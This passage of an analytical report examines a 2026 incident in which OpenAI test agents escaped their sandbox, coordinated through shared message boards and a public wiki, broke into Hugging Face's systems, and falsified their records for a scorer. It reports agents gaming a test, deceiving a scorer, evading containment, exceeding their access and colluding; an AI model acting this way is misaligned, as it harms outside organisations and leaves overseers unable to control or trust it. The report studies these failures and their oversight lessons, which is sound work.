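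It is less clear whether the rest of that clause fits. The agents tried hard to mislead the scorer about how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI says it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers, and that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors received. OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control. A regulator could reply that agents that falsify their records for a scorer might do the same for a monitor. Either way, if the July incident was a critical safety incident under California law, it was because the agents deceived OpenAI, since their break-in at another company doesn't meet the definition by itself.

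New York's RAISE Act takes effect only in January 2027, so it did not apply in July. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have fit better. It covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". What happened in July had both features, so the argument would have been about whether it gave the required evidence of risk. Later amendments replaced this wording with a definition close to California's.

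The OECD's definitions cover the development of AI as well as its use, so they apply to tests. The theft of private code and data makes the July event an AI incident, because the definition includes breaches of intellectual property rights and sets no minimum amount of harm. The planted file that nobody loaded is an AI hazard. A reporting system could use this distinction to record near misses as well as actual harm.

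Older laws against hacking also don't require an injury. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet. The difficulty is intent, because the law mainly applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do so.

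### Whether potential harm is too speculative to count

Lawmakers have a reason to prefer realised harm. If someone imagines a worse ending to an event, nobody can prove that it would not have happened. A company might exaggerate the potential harm to make its model sound powerful, or a campaigner might exaggerate it to make the model sound deadly. In the invented example at the start of this section, changing one small probability raised the expected harm from $5.4 million to $14.4 million, and hardly anyone could say which figure was right.

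But grading an incident without its potential harm still involves a guess, because it gives every worse outcome a probability of zero. That would reduce Davis-Besse to a maintenance problem and the Belfast take-off to a broken light.

The nuclear and aviation methods limit exaggeration in ways that would also work for AI. The analyst must start from the state the event actually reached, name each further step, and account for the defences that were still working. The claim that agents could have altered software used by Hugging Face's customers passes this test. The agents had permission to change source code and had drafted a change, and an engineer could examine how likely the remaining checks were to miss it. A claim that they could have shut down hospitals fails unless somebody can show the steps from those servers to a hospital.

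The grading rules also have to be set before the event, and they must allow for low grades. If every AI incident were graded as a near catastrophe, the grades wouldn't distinguish serious incidents from minor ones. The US nuclear regulator screens out events with less than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage, and the international scale limits how high an event can be rated for weakened defences alone.

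We still can't calculate a precise figure for July. Nuclear analysts have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for sandboxes or for how often staff act on an alert. The calculation is also harder. My simplified nuclear example multiplied two probabilities because the backups failed independently, but a persistent agent that gets past one barrier goes on to look for a weakness in the next, so multiplying the barriers' failure rates would understate the danger. An estimate for July should therefore be a wide range, which could still help rank incidents even if it couldn't give an exact value for any one of them.

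Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on imagined outcomes. They describe what happened in July as a series of conventional safeguard failures for which the law can hold companies accountable, and they object to accounts that centre on "rogue" agents. An investigator can establish which safeguards failed, who knew, and what they decided, without estimating any probabilities. This approach is close to the nuclear scale's third criterion. It can't fully replace an estimate of potential harm, because a safeguard's failure matters more when the hazard it guards against is dangerous. The nuclear scale accounts for this by giving lower maximum grades to facilities that could not cause a major accident.

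## Why a predictable failure can still be a serious one

Some people argue that the July incident was predictable, so it taught nobody anything and gives no new reason to worry. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom describes a similar reaction to the news that Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Haggstrom calls it "exactly the wrong reaction" to conclude that all is well because such break-ins are already standard and nothing truly bad has come of them.

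The argument's first step is doubtful, because someone who expected agents to escape from a test could still have learned from the events of July that hundreds of them might work together. An observer who had expected all of it would have no new reason to worry, but that doesn't mean they would have no reason at all. A patient who has long suspected a serious illness learns little from a test that confirms it, but is still seriously ill.

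In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, is alarmed by the hack but not surprised. Toner calls it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

### Two observers and one incident

An invented example shows how the less surprised of two people can be the more worried. Let H be the hypothesis that agents readily break their limits when stuck. Suppose an incident like the one in July has a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.05 if H is false. Before the incident, observer A thinks H is 90% likely, and observer B thinks it is 10% likely.

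To find how probable each observer thought the incident was, add up the two ways it could happen:

A: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

B: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

The surprisal is therefore 0.46 bits for A and 3 bits for B. After the incident, each observer's probability for H is the share of the incident's total prior probability that came from H being true. That share is 0.72/0.725, or 99%, for A and 0.08/0.125, or 64%, for B.

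Suppose that a severe event next year has a probability of 10% if H is true and 0.5% if H is false. Each observer estimates the event's probability by averaging those two figures, weighted by how likely they think H is to be true or false.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in H before the incident | 90% | 10% |
| Surprisal of the incident | 0.46 bits | 3 bits |
| Belief in H after the incident | 99% | 64% |
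| Probability of a severe event, before | about 9% | about 1.5% |
| Probability of a severe event, after | 9.9% | 6.6% |

B has changed their mind far more and now thinks a severe event is over four times as likely as before. A's estimate has risen by less than one percentage point but is still higher than B's. Surprise reflects how far a belief moved, so A can be less surprised than B and still have more reason for concern, which depends on how likely the event now seems and how much harm it would cause.

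The incident was equally strong evidence for both observers. It was sixteen times as probable if H was true as if it was false, so it multiplied each observer's odds by sixteen. A was already close to certain, and A's odds rose from 9:1 to 144:1, while B's rose from 1:9 to 16:9.

An observer who is less surprised isn't always more concerned. If A believed that the chance of a severe event was one in 10,000 whether or not H was true, A would expect more break-ins but worry little about them. A shopkeeper can be sure that people will steal from the shop every week without expecting any of them to burn it down. Anyone who finds July reassuring therefore needs a reason, beyond having predicted it, to think that such behaviour seldom leads to severe harm.

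### Surprise and harm in four cases

Outside this arithmetic, too, surprising events can be harmless and expected ones can be terrible.

| | Little harm to people | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | An agent today repeats the boat-race trick, circling for points instead of finishing | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Surprising | The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | US fighters shoot down two US helicopters over Iraq, 1994 |

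The boat-racing agent may have surprised the people who trained it a decade ago, but developers now expect this kind of reward hacking. Predictable failures can still be serious, though. Fortune called a major hurricane striking New Orleans "the most predictable and predicted disaster in recent memory", and Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people.

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explains that four things failed at once at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half the reactor core melted, but the containment held and nobody died.

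The 1994 shooting killed all 26 people on board the helicopters. Perrow gives the wrong place and date for it, but he notes that the weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighters even flew past to look at the helicopters before firing.

The July incident belongs in the left-hand column because it did only modest damage. Its row depends on how one describes it.

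### Normal accidents

Perrow calls some accidents "normal", meaning they are bound to happen in certain systems, even if only rarely. Two features make a system prone to them. The first is interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one failure quickly sets off the next and leaves little time to step in. Designers can't anticipate every combination of small failures in such a system, so eventually one will get past the safeguards.

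Perrow could therefore predict that nuclear plants would have more accidents without being able to say which parts would fail. He meant this prediction to alarm people. The staff at Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but Perrow worried more that one would eventually have happened even if they had. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended abandoning it, cutting it back sharply, or redesigning it so that failures stay separate.

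What happened in July, as OpenAI explains it, sounds like a normal accident. The company attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence, and messages from other agents. The package store that all the sandboxes shared is also what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, a single component that links parts of a system meant to be separate.

But the theory doesn't fit the July incident very well. In Perrow's typical system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, and events move too fast for people to stop them. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Perrow puts disasters caused by clear mistakes in a different class, which he considers much more common and preventable. He includes the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which by his figures killed between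 4,000 and 10,000 people, so an ordinary, avoidable failure can still be catastrophic.

The combination also looks less rare given that all three factors were in place before July and were likely to occur together again in any large run of that test.

Perrow criticises investigators who blame an accident on two conditions found at the scene without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. A third condition may have made the difference. Applying this to the events in July would mean comparing the agents that attacked Hugging Face with equally stuck agents that had access to the same store but didn't attack. If most such agents stayed within their limits, impossible tasks and a shared store can't be the whole explanation.

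### Predictable surprises

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study how organisations make decisions, use the term "predictable surprises" for disasters that leaders could have expected but failed to prepare for. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise*, Bazerman gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, that hijackers had tried to turn an airliner into a missile aimed at the Eiffel Tower in 1994, and that security checks at American airports were lax. It didn't know that hijackers would take four planes and attack New York and Washington, but it could have improved the checks without knowing that.

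Bazerman blames the failure to act partly on common habits of thought. People are too optimistic, underestimate their own share of the blame, care too little about the future, and avoid causing a small harm even to prevent a large one. They are also reluctant to spend money on a problem they have never experienced vividly. An incident can reduce this reluctance even if it contains little new information. Bazerman's account would lead one to expect a remark like Sam Altman's about feeling the incident "viscerally", even from someone whose company had studied the risk for years.

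Whether July was a predictable surprise depends on whose knowledge counts. One version of Bazerman's definition requires that the necessary information was available, and the other requires that the leaders already had all of it. July meets the first, since some OpenAI staff knew about the message boards. It may not meet the second, because the leaders in charge of the response did not know about them.

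West's *Predicting the unpredictable* summarises Watkins and Bazerman's remedy, which is to recognise a threat, give it priority and then mobilise against it. The responders on 27 June understood the alert, but the run still went on, so OpenAI had trouble with more than recognition.

Bazerman expects many readers to doubt that the 2001 attacks were a predictable surprise, and the risk of hindsight bias partly justifies that doubt. The idea is more persuasive when someone applies it before the event, as he did with climate change in 2006. Developers now have enough information to expect more break-ins by stuck agents, so if they fail to prepare, the next one will be a predictable surprise by either definition.

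### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Many security specialists think the July incident had less to do with AI than the headlines suggested. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues this in detail in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI had put a component with network access inside the boundary that was supposed to isolate its agents, and let every agent reach it. Horatau calls this plain bad design. Engineers have struggled with leaky sandboxes for over thirty years. They build modern ones, such as those in web browsers, assuming that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

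Casper, one of the researchers interviewed by Scientific American, also criticized the engineering, saying that the test was apparently neither well sandboxed nor well monitored.

Horatau concludes that nearly everything OpenAI presents as a sign of its models' capability came from the models and a badly built environment together. That is a good reason not to treat the break-in as a clean measurement of skill, but it isn't a reason to expect less harm. Horatau says the model did what one would expect, which was to "use the gaps in the environment to achieve its goals". Someone who expects that of agents agrees with observer A about H. Horatau also says that most mid-sized organisations would recognise the same failures in their own systems. If so, the outlook is worse because the failure is ordinary, since agents will find similar gaps in many other places.

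Klonick (2026), a law professor, takes the same view in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, writing that the models escaped "because someone left the door open." Klonick argues that OpenAI turned an embarrassing lapse into an advertisement for how powerful its models were. Lawmakers who accept that version may choose the wrong remedy, such as a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. Klonick would prefer required incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

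An open door is a fair description of part of what happened. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who makes the same comparison for some of the outside accounts that agents entered. The article adds that the model still took advantage. Easy access explains how the agents got into those accounts, but not why they tried. They also had to find previously unknown flaws to get out of OpenAI's sandbox, so that route was not simply open.

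This explanation is reassuring only if poor containment made the incident equally likely whether or not agents readily break limits. Suppose a third observer, C, joins the worked example with the same initial 10% belief in H as B, but thinks the containment was so poor that the incident had a probability of 0.8 either way. The incident then surprises C by only 0.32 bits and gives C no evidence about H, so C still puts the chance of a severe event at about 1.5%. A was also unsurprised, but A's estimate is nearly seven times as high.

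C can be right only if agents that generally respect their limits still attack another company. Poor containment alone can't cause that, because such agents wouldn't exploit it.

A milder version is more plausible. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so even a weak tendency to break limits could have caused an incident once the sandbox leaked. Suppose this raises the probability of an incident if H is false from 0.05 to 0.4. The incident is then only twice as probable under H, so B's belief in H rises to 18% instead of 64%, and B's estimate for a severe event becomes 2.2% instead of 6.6%. This reduction is large and legitimate, but B is still more worried than before the incident. The true figure is hard to judge. About 700 agents took part, which is too many to call a few outliers, but they were copying each other, so they don't count as 700 independent pieces of evidence.

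### Was the story inflated?

If the July reports were false or badly exaggerated, people who believed them should worry less. Haggstrom describes the most extreme claim of this kind, a suggestion by the robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström that OpenAI might have staged the incident for publicity. But Hugging Face announced the break-in and went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt. Klonick, who thinks OpenAI exploited the incident, also says the company didn't stage it.

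Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, agrees that the events happened but thinks journalists and researchers uncritically accepted the industry's version of them. Higgins argues that the agents weren't really cheating or hacking, because OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly and they were following instructions when they coordinated.

Wijk and colleagues report that these agents were meant to be fully isolated from one another. If the agents had instead been told to coordinate, that would be a strong reason to worry less, because we could learn little from July about what agents do against instructions. Such an instruction would also supply much of what observer C's view lacks. OpenAI does train models to work together on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. However, a habit learned in training differs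 from an instruction and is harder to switch off.

Higgins's stronger argument is that the outside investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards. Higgins infers that either the agents had permission to reach Hugging Face or the restrictions on them were inadequate. The restrictions were inadequate, which is no reason to feel reassured about the next test.

People who believed an exaggerated account should be less concerned once it is corrected. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus finds it "at least a bit less scary" that the system was trying to cheat on a test rather than take over the world. But he also expects more incidents of this kind and sees no guarantee that anyone can prevent them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" as a misleading human comparison, but also reports three major incidents and growing calls from researchers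 to slow AI development.

Haggstrom replies to a related argument by Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, that the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Haggstrom agrees, but compares the case to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips causes a catastrophe because it pursues that goal too well. The thought experiment shows only that an assigned goal can lead to disaster, not how likely that is. In July, the assigned goal of passing a test was enough to lead agents into another company's servers, which gives the point some practical support.

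The agents' narrow goal is less reassuring because many continued after they had nothing more to gain. OpenAI reports that they were still working on Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. Some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

### Foreseeability and responsibility

Nguyen and colleagues blame failed safeguards, not rogue agents. They describe a 64-day sequence that began on 26 May, when an OpenAI team first saw agents using a message board, and ended on 29 July, when the company shut down the last active version of the research model. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at several points in between but did not. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these events were not "unforeseeable 'escapes'" and that investigators should begin with what managers decided.

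Their timeline makes the decision to let the June run continue look worse than it was. In the entry for 27 June, they say 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on the board staff had discovered. Those figures are for a later board, which agents started on 8 July, so staff had not seen activity on that scale when they let the June run continue.

The law gives foreseeability much the same role. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula. A party is at fault if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

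*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose better monitoring would have cost a developer $1 million, and a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If the developer should have put the chance of a break-in at 10%, the expected loss is $5 million and failing to buy the monitoring is negligent. If the chance was only 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 and going without the monitoring is not negligent. So the more predictable an incident was, the stronger the case against whoever allowed it. An injured party would try to prove that the incident was predictable, while a company has an interest in calling it unprecedented.

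OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

Deciding who was at fault doesn't by itself change the chance of another incident. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. They may be right, but a developer that can control its agents and doesn't is still dangerous. Blame lowers expected harm when it leads companies to act differently. Marcus thinks only clear liability would make the industry slow down. Toner proposes regular outside scrutiny, such as running companies' current pre-release tests every three months on the best models they use internally.

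The July losses also fell partly on people who had no say in the test. Perrow lists this among the reasons preventable accidents keep happening in dangerous industries, along with pressure to produce and investigations run by people with interests to protect. A company that bears only part of the expected loss tends to spend too little on prevention, even if it predicts the loss perfectly.

### When predictability should reassure

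Predicting a failure makes people safer only if they can act on the warning. Perrow notes that when the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, there were a few hours' warning and only a few people died. Forecasters also saw Hurricane Katrina coming, but many residents of New Orleans had no way to leave.

Toner and Horatau seem to disagree about whether anyone knows how to prevent an incident like July's because they are thinking of different remedies. Engineers know how to isolate test agents from the internet and from each other, but nobody yet knows how to train a capable, persistent agent that can be relied on never to look for a way around its limits. Isolation would probably have prevented this break-in, but it offers less protection when an agent's work requires internet access.

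A remedy must also address the cause, not just its latest effect. OpenAI's repairs in early July closed one route, but agents that were still stuck soon found others.

How widely monitors are used matters as much as how well they work. Before July, OpenAI was already using monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim may be a little generous, because the company had by then used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour.

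In the invented example, suppose a monitor prevents 99% of the severe events that would occur if H is true. If developers use it on all their agents, observer A's estimate falls from 9.9% to about 0.1%. If they use it on only half, and severe events are equally likely in either half, the estimate falls only to about 5%. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would barely lower the estimate further.

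OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a rule that might have stopped the run of 27 June. OpenAI is also expanding its use of scorers that reward agents for correctly reporting a broken task or stopping safely, which addresses the cause. If these measures work and OpenAI applies them consistently, there is good reason to worry less about a repeat of July at OpenAI, but less reason to relax about other developers or about agents that misbehave in some new way. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

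## When an incident with little harm is a warning

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, about 25 years before workers there found the corroded reactor lid. The valve lets steam out of the reactor's cooling system when the pressure gets too high, and should then close. Because it stayed open, the system kept losing water. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank where the operators measured the level, so their reading rose while the total amount of water fell. They concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about twenty minutes, they realised that the valve was open, and they blocked the pipe leading to it. The event injured nobody and did not damage the core.

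On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators saw the same misleading rise in the water level and cut back the same kind of pumps. This time they took more than two hours to find the open valve, and much of the core melted.

Davis-Besse was nearly new and had been running at 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off little heat after the reactor shut down. Three Mile Island had been running at 97%. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo warning that the Davis-Besse event could have damaged the fuel at full power, and asked the company to tell operators to leave the emergency pumps on. Another department raised a technical question about his advice, and the memo stalled. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island found that no new instructions had gone out in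 the thirteen months between the memo and the accident.

Dunn argued from a small harm to a larger danger, using two premises. First, the cause was present elsewhere, since other plants had the same design and trained their operators in the same way. Second, the low power and quick diagnosis that had kept the harm small could not be counted on again. People who worry about AI agents usually add a third premise, that the agents' reach is growing faster than the defences against them.

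If the cause of an incident keeps recurring and the protection against it is unreliable, a larger harm is likely eventually. For example, if each similar incident has a 5% chance of ending badly, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty will. Only the further claim that the danger is increasing requires growing reach.

### Is the cause present elsewhere?

Someone who thinks the July incident was a freak event can point to its unusual circumstances: a hacking test, a badly isolated package store, and an unreleased model, HPIM, that OpenAI has since locked away. If that combination caused the incident, the cause may be gone.

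The best evidence against this view comes from DseWiki, a small and largely dormant German wiki for programmers. In late August, a group of researchers called the Nightingale collective searched the public web for traces of unauthorised AI agents and found that agents had turned the wiki into a message board. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline in the group's report, published on 4 September. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

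*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter for Reuters, reports a total of more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names the agents chose for themselves. About half the agents picked names suggesting a link to OpenAI. When the moderator began deleting pages, agents made backup copies. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

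The agents' assignment matters more here than the number of edits. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the Nightingale researchers' view that the agents were doing a web-lookup task and could read the internet but were not supposed to write on it. They found a way to write, then asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. A lookup task seems more likely than a test of hacking ability, which is how Ars Technica says the setting is probably best described, because one of the pages the agents tried to save was about US construction wages. Willison adds that the tasks seem to have had a time limit, which would explain why the agents wanted ready-made answers.

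If that is right, agents did not need a hacking test or OpenAI's package store to build a forbidden channel and use it to cheat. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the findings suggest rogue behaviour may not be confined to tests of hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified several more websites with similar activity, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported a day later that volunteers kept finding new ones.

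All this still concerns one company over a few months, and if the wiki agents ran on HPIM or a closely related model, the cause might be how OpenAI trained one family of models. The cases at AISI and Anthropic count against that explanation because they involved another developer's models. An event on 19 July also counts against it, because agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

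Researchers could settle the matter by giving models from several developers a mixture of possible and impossible office tasks, with the same safeguards as the versions customers use, and publishing how often the agents break into something or set up a channel of their own. A rate close to zero would mean the cause is present only in tests run without those safeguards. Developers run many such tests, so the cause would still exist, but they could address it there.

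### Why the July damage stayed limited

The most reassuring explanation for the limited damage is that Hugging Face's defences worked. The company noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out within about two days of their first commands, without knowing whose agents they were. If most companies can do the same, we should expect little harm next time.

The table sorts the things that limited the damage into defences and luck. A measure counts as a defence if people took it to stop intruders and it should work again. Anything else that helped counts as luck.

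| What limited the damage | Defence or luck | What it would take to work again |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's controls refused some of the agents' requests | Defence | The controls have no flaw that the agents can find |
| Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July | Probably luck | The same unexplained event happens at a useful moment |
| A leading agent appeared to lose interest in Hugging Face | Luck | The victim has nothing the agents want |
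| Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July | Defence | The victim notices in time |
| The agents tried to deceive a scorer and mostly ignored human reviewers | Luck | The agents again have no reason to hide from people |

The mass stop is the hardest to classify. It could have been a routine limit on how long agents may run, which would be a partial defence because it would recur. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents that stopped came from two batches launched at different times. If each agent had reached a fixed running time, the two batches should have stopped at different moments. The investigators also saw no agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out together. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can't have been responding to it. Its records of what ended those runs would show whether the cause was a fault, a scheduled event or a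 person stopping the test for another reason.

The stop was only part of the explanation, because the agents that survived it kept going. One of them drafted its change to Hugging Face's private source code on 13 July, more than a day after the attack's main coordinators had gone. But the stop came only about nine and a half hours after the first command on Hugging Face's servers. Without it, the full group would have had at least another 22 hours before the company shut the agents out, more than twice the time they had already had.

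The loss of interest is easier to explain. The agent that had taken over from the message board's founder hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack in their test. It sent other agents to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seems to have turned away. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget. Agents looking for something that Hugging Face did have would have had a reason to stay. Even a target with nothing more to offer isn't reliably safe, because some of the July agents kept working on the company's systems after they had found their flags.

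Hugging Face's final response was clearly a defence, and it worked. The company revoked the stolen credentials and had Modal close the outside machine the agents were using as a base. Some of the remaining agents mistook the resulting errors for maintenance and waited. One posted on the board that the route no longer worked.

Hugging Face's defences ended the attack, but how far the agents got before then depended a lot on luck. OpenAI was less lucky, since the same agents and their successors went on to do more inside its systems. To find out how much a typical company can rely on its defences, someone would have to run drills in which a supervised group of agents attacks a consenting company until its staff stop them. OpenAI similarly advises organisations to keep attacking their own systems with AI agents to check that their defences still work.

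### Are agents outpacing the defences?

Defenders have advantages. They own the systems, can read the source code and logs, and can use the same models as the attackers. The sandbox that failed in July was also poor, as the security engineer Horatau argued, and OpenAI has since rebuilt much of it. The failure shows that agents had become able to get past a weak defence, but it is little evidence of whether they could get past a strong one.

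OpenAI's technical report stresses that an attacker needs little, because systems change all the time, staff open gaps by accident, and a large group of agents can find a single mistake in an otherwise perfect configuration. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra made the boldest forecast in late August, expecting that within six months, or by around February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Even if that forecast proves right, it won't show how likely agents are to attempt such an operation.

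One incident isn't enough to measure how fast agents' reach is growing. A developer could measure this by keeping one well-built sandbox unchanged and testing every new model against it. More frequent escapes would show that the agents' reach was growing. The developer could also test each new model against the latest sandbox, where more frequent escapes would show that the defences were falling behind.

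### The signal value of an accident

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody, yet it changed the nuclear industry. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic attributes this to what the accident seemed to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance outside their families, because people think they understand trains, but a small reactor accident can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic calls this an accident's signal potential. He asked people to rate how much an accident involving each of 30 hazards would serve as a warning, by providing new information about the chance of similar or more destructive accidents. Hazards that people dreaded and thought were poorly understood scored highest.

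Those ratings measure people's beliefs, which can be wrong. An expert may learn a great deal from a dull accident and nothing new from a frightening one. A better test, from the earlier example of observers A and B, is how much more probable the event is if the danger is real than if it isn't. By that test the Davis-Besse event was a strong signal, but it was dull, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed it.

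The wiki case also did little direct harm, limited to some vandalised pages and a moderator's time. It mattered much more as a warning, because it showed agents building a forbidden channel outside any hacking test. Reporting rules based on harm will keep missing cases like this one. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI told the public about the case only after the researchers had. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that looks nothing like a security incident but still reveals how models behave.

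### How near misses come to look like successes

Even people who know about a near miss often draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped some checks to save time. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw ruined it. In a third, the same flaw appeared but did no damage because the spacecraft happened to be at a safe angle to the sun. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

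In a second experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. All of them learned the probability that driving would wreck a wheel. Those who also learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley found that these participants had not lowered their estimate of the probability, but the same probability felt less dangerous to them.

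The safe drives should have made no difference if the stated probability was right. If the chance of a crash was 40% per drive, three drives in a row would end safely 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so a short run of safe drives is not unusual even when the risk is very high. A longer run would be a reason to doubt the 40%, but people relax well before they have one.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who heard that earlier hurricanes had spared a house tended to take fewer precautions. A visible sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that had fallen on a neighbour's car, worked against this effect. The way someone describes a near miss can therefore make it look like proof of resilience or proof of vulnerability. "Five datasets" and "administrator access to several clusters" are both true descriptions of what happened in July, but they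 would probably give readers different ideas of what to do next.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how a whole organisation can make this mistake. Engineers had designed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings that sealed them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had. They studied the damage, decided that the safety margin was large enough, and kept flying. When later flights ended safely despite damaged rings, engineers took this as evidence that such damage was acceptable, and a departure from the design came to seem normal. On a cold morning in January 1986, the rings failed and seven astronauts died.

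Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. It didn't require anyone to break the rules, and on Vaughan's account the managers mostly followed them. The warnings were hard to interpret at the time because some were weak, some came mixed with good news, and some had become so frequent that they seemed routine.

### The signals before July

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

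| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 21 June | Agents were using a German wiki as a message board | They probably stopped the activity a day later | The agents' habit of building such boards |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the research network and using the package store to communicate | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | The agents' administrator access to the store |
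| 4–5 July | The store failed, and responders found unauthorised accounts | They took it offline and fixed the known flaws | A shared store, and agents inclined to probe it |
| 7 July | The fixes were in place | OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations | Impossible tasks and very persistent agents |

The June date for the wiki is the least certain. The Nightingale researchers, whom Clark quotes, wrote that OpenAI found out and that activity "plummeted" a day later, "likely due to OpenAI intervention". Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI officials learned of the episode weeks before September. Both accounts could be true if a few employees noticed the wiki in June and senior officials did not hear about it until the summer. If so, people at OpenAI had seen an unauthorised message board on the public internet less than a week before the alert of 27 June.

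That alert fits Vaughan's description of a routine signal. The agents were taking a hacking test, so staff would have expected hostile-looking activity on the network. Agents had also been leaving each other notes since May, and nothing terrible had followed. But OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue, so normalisation is only one possible explanation. The on-call staff may not have known about the earlier boards, or may have thought the test too valuable to interrupt. Staff took the whole system offline on 5 July, which also counts against the idea that OpenAI had come to accept anything its agents did.

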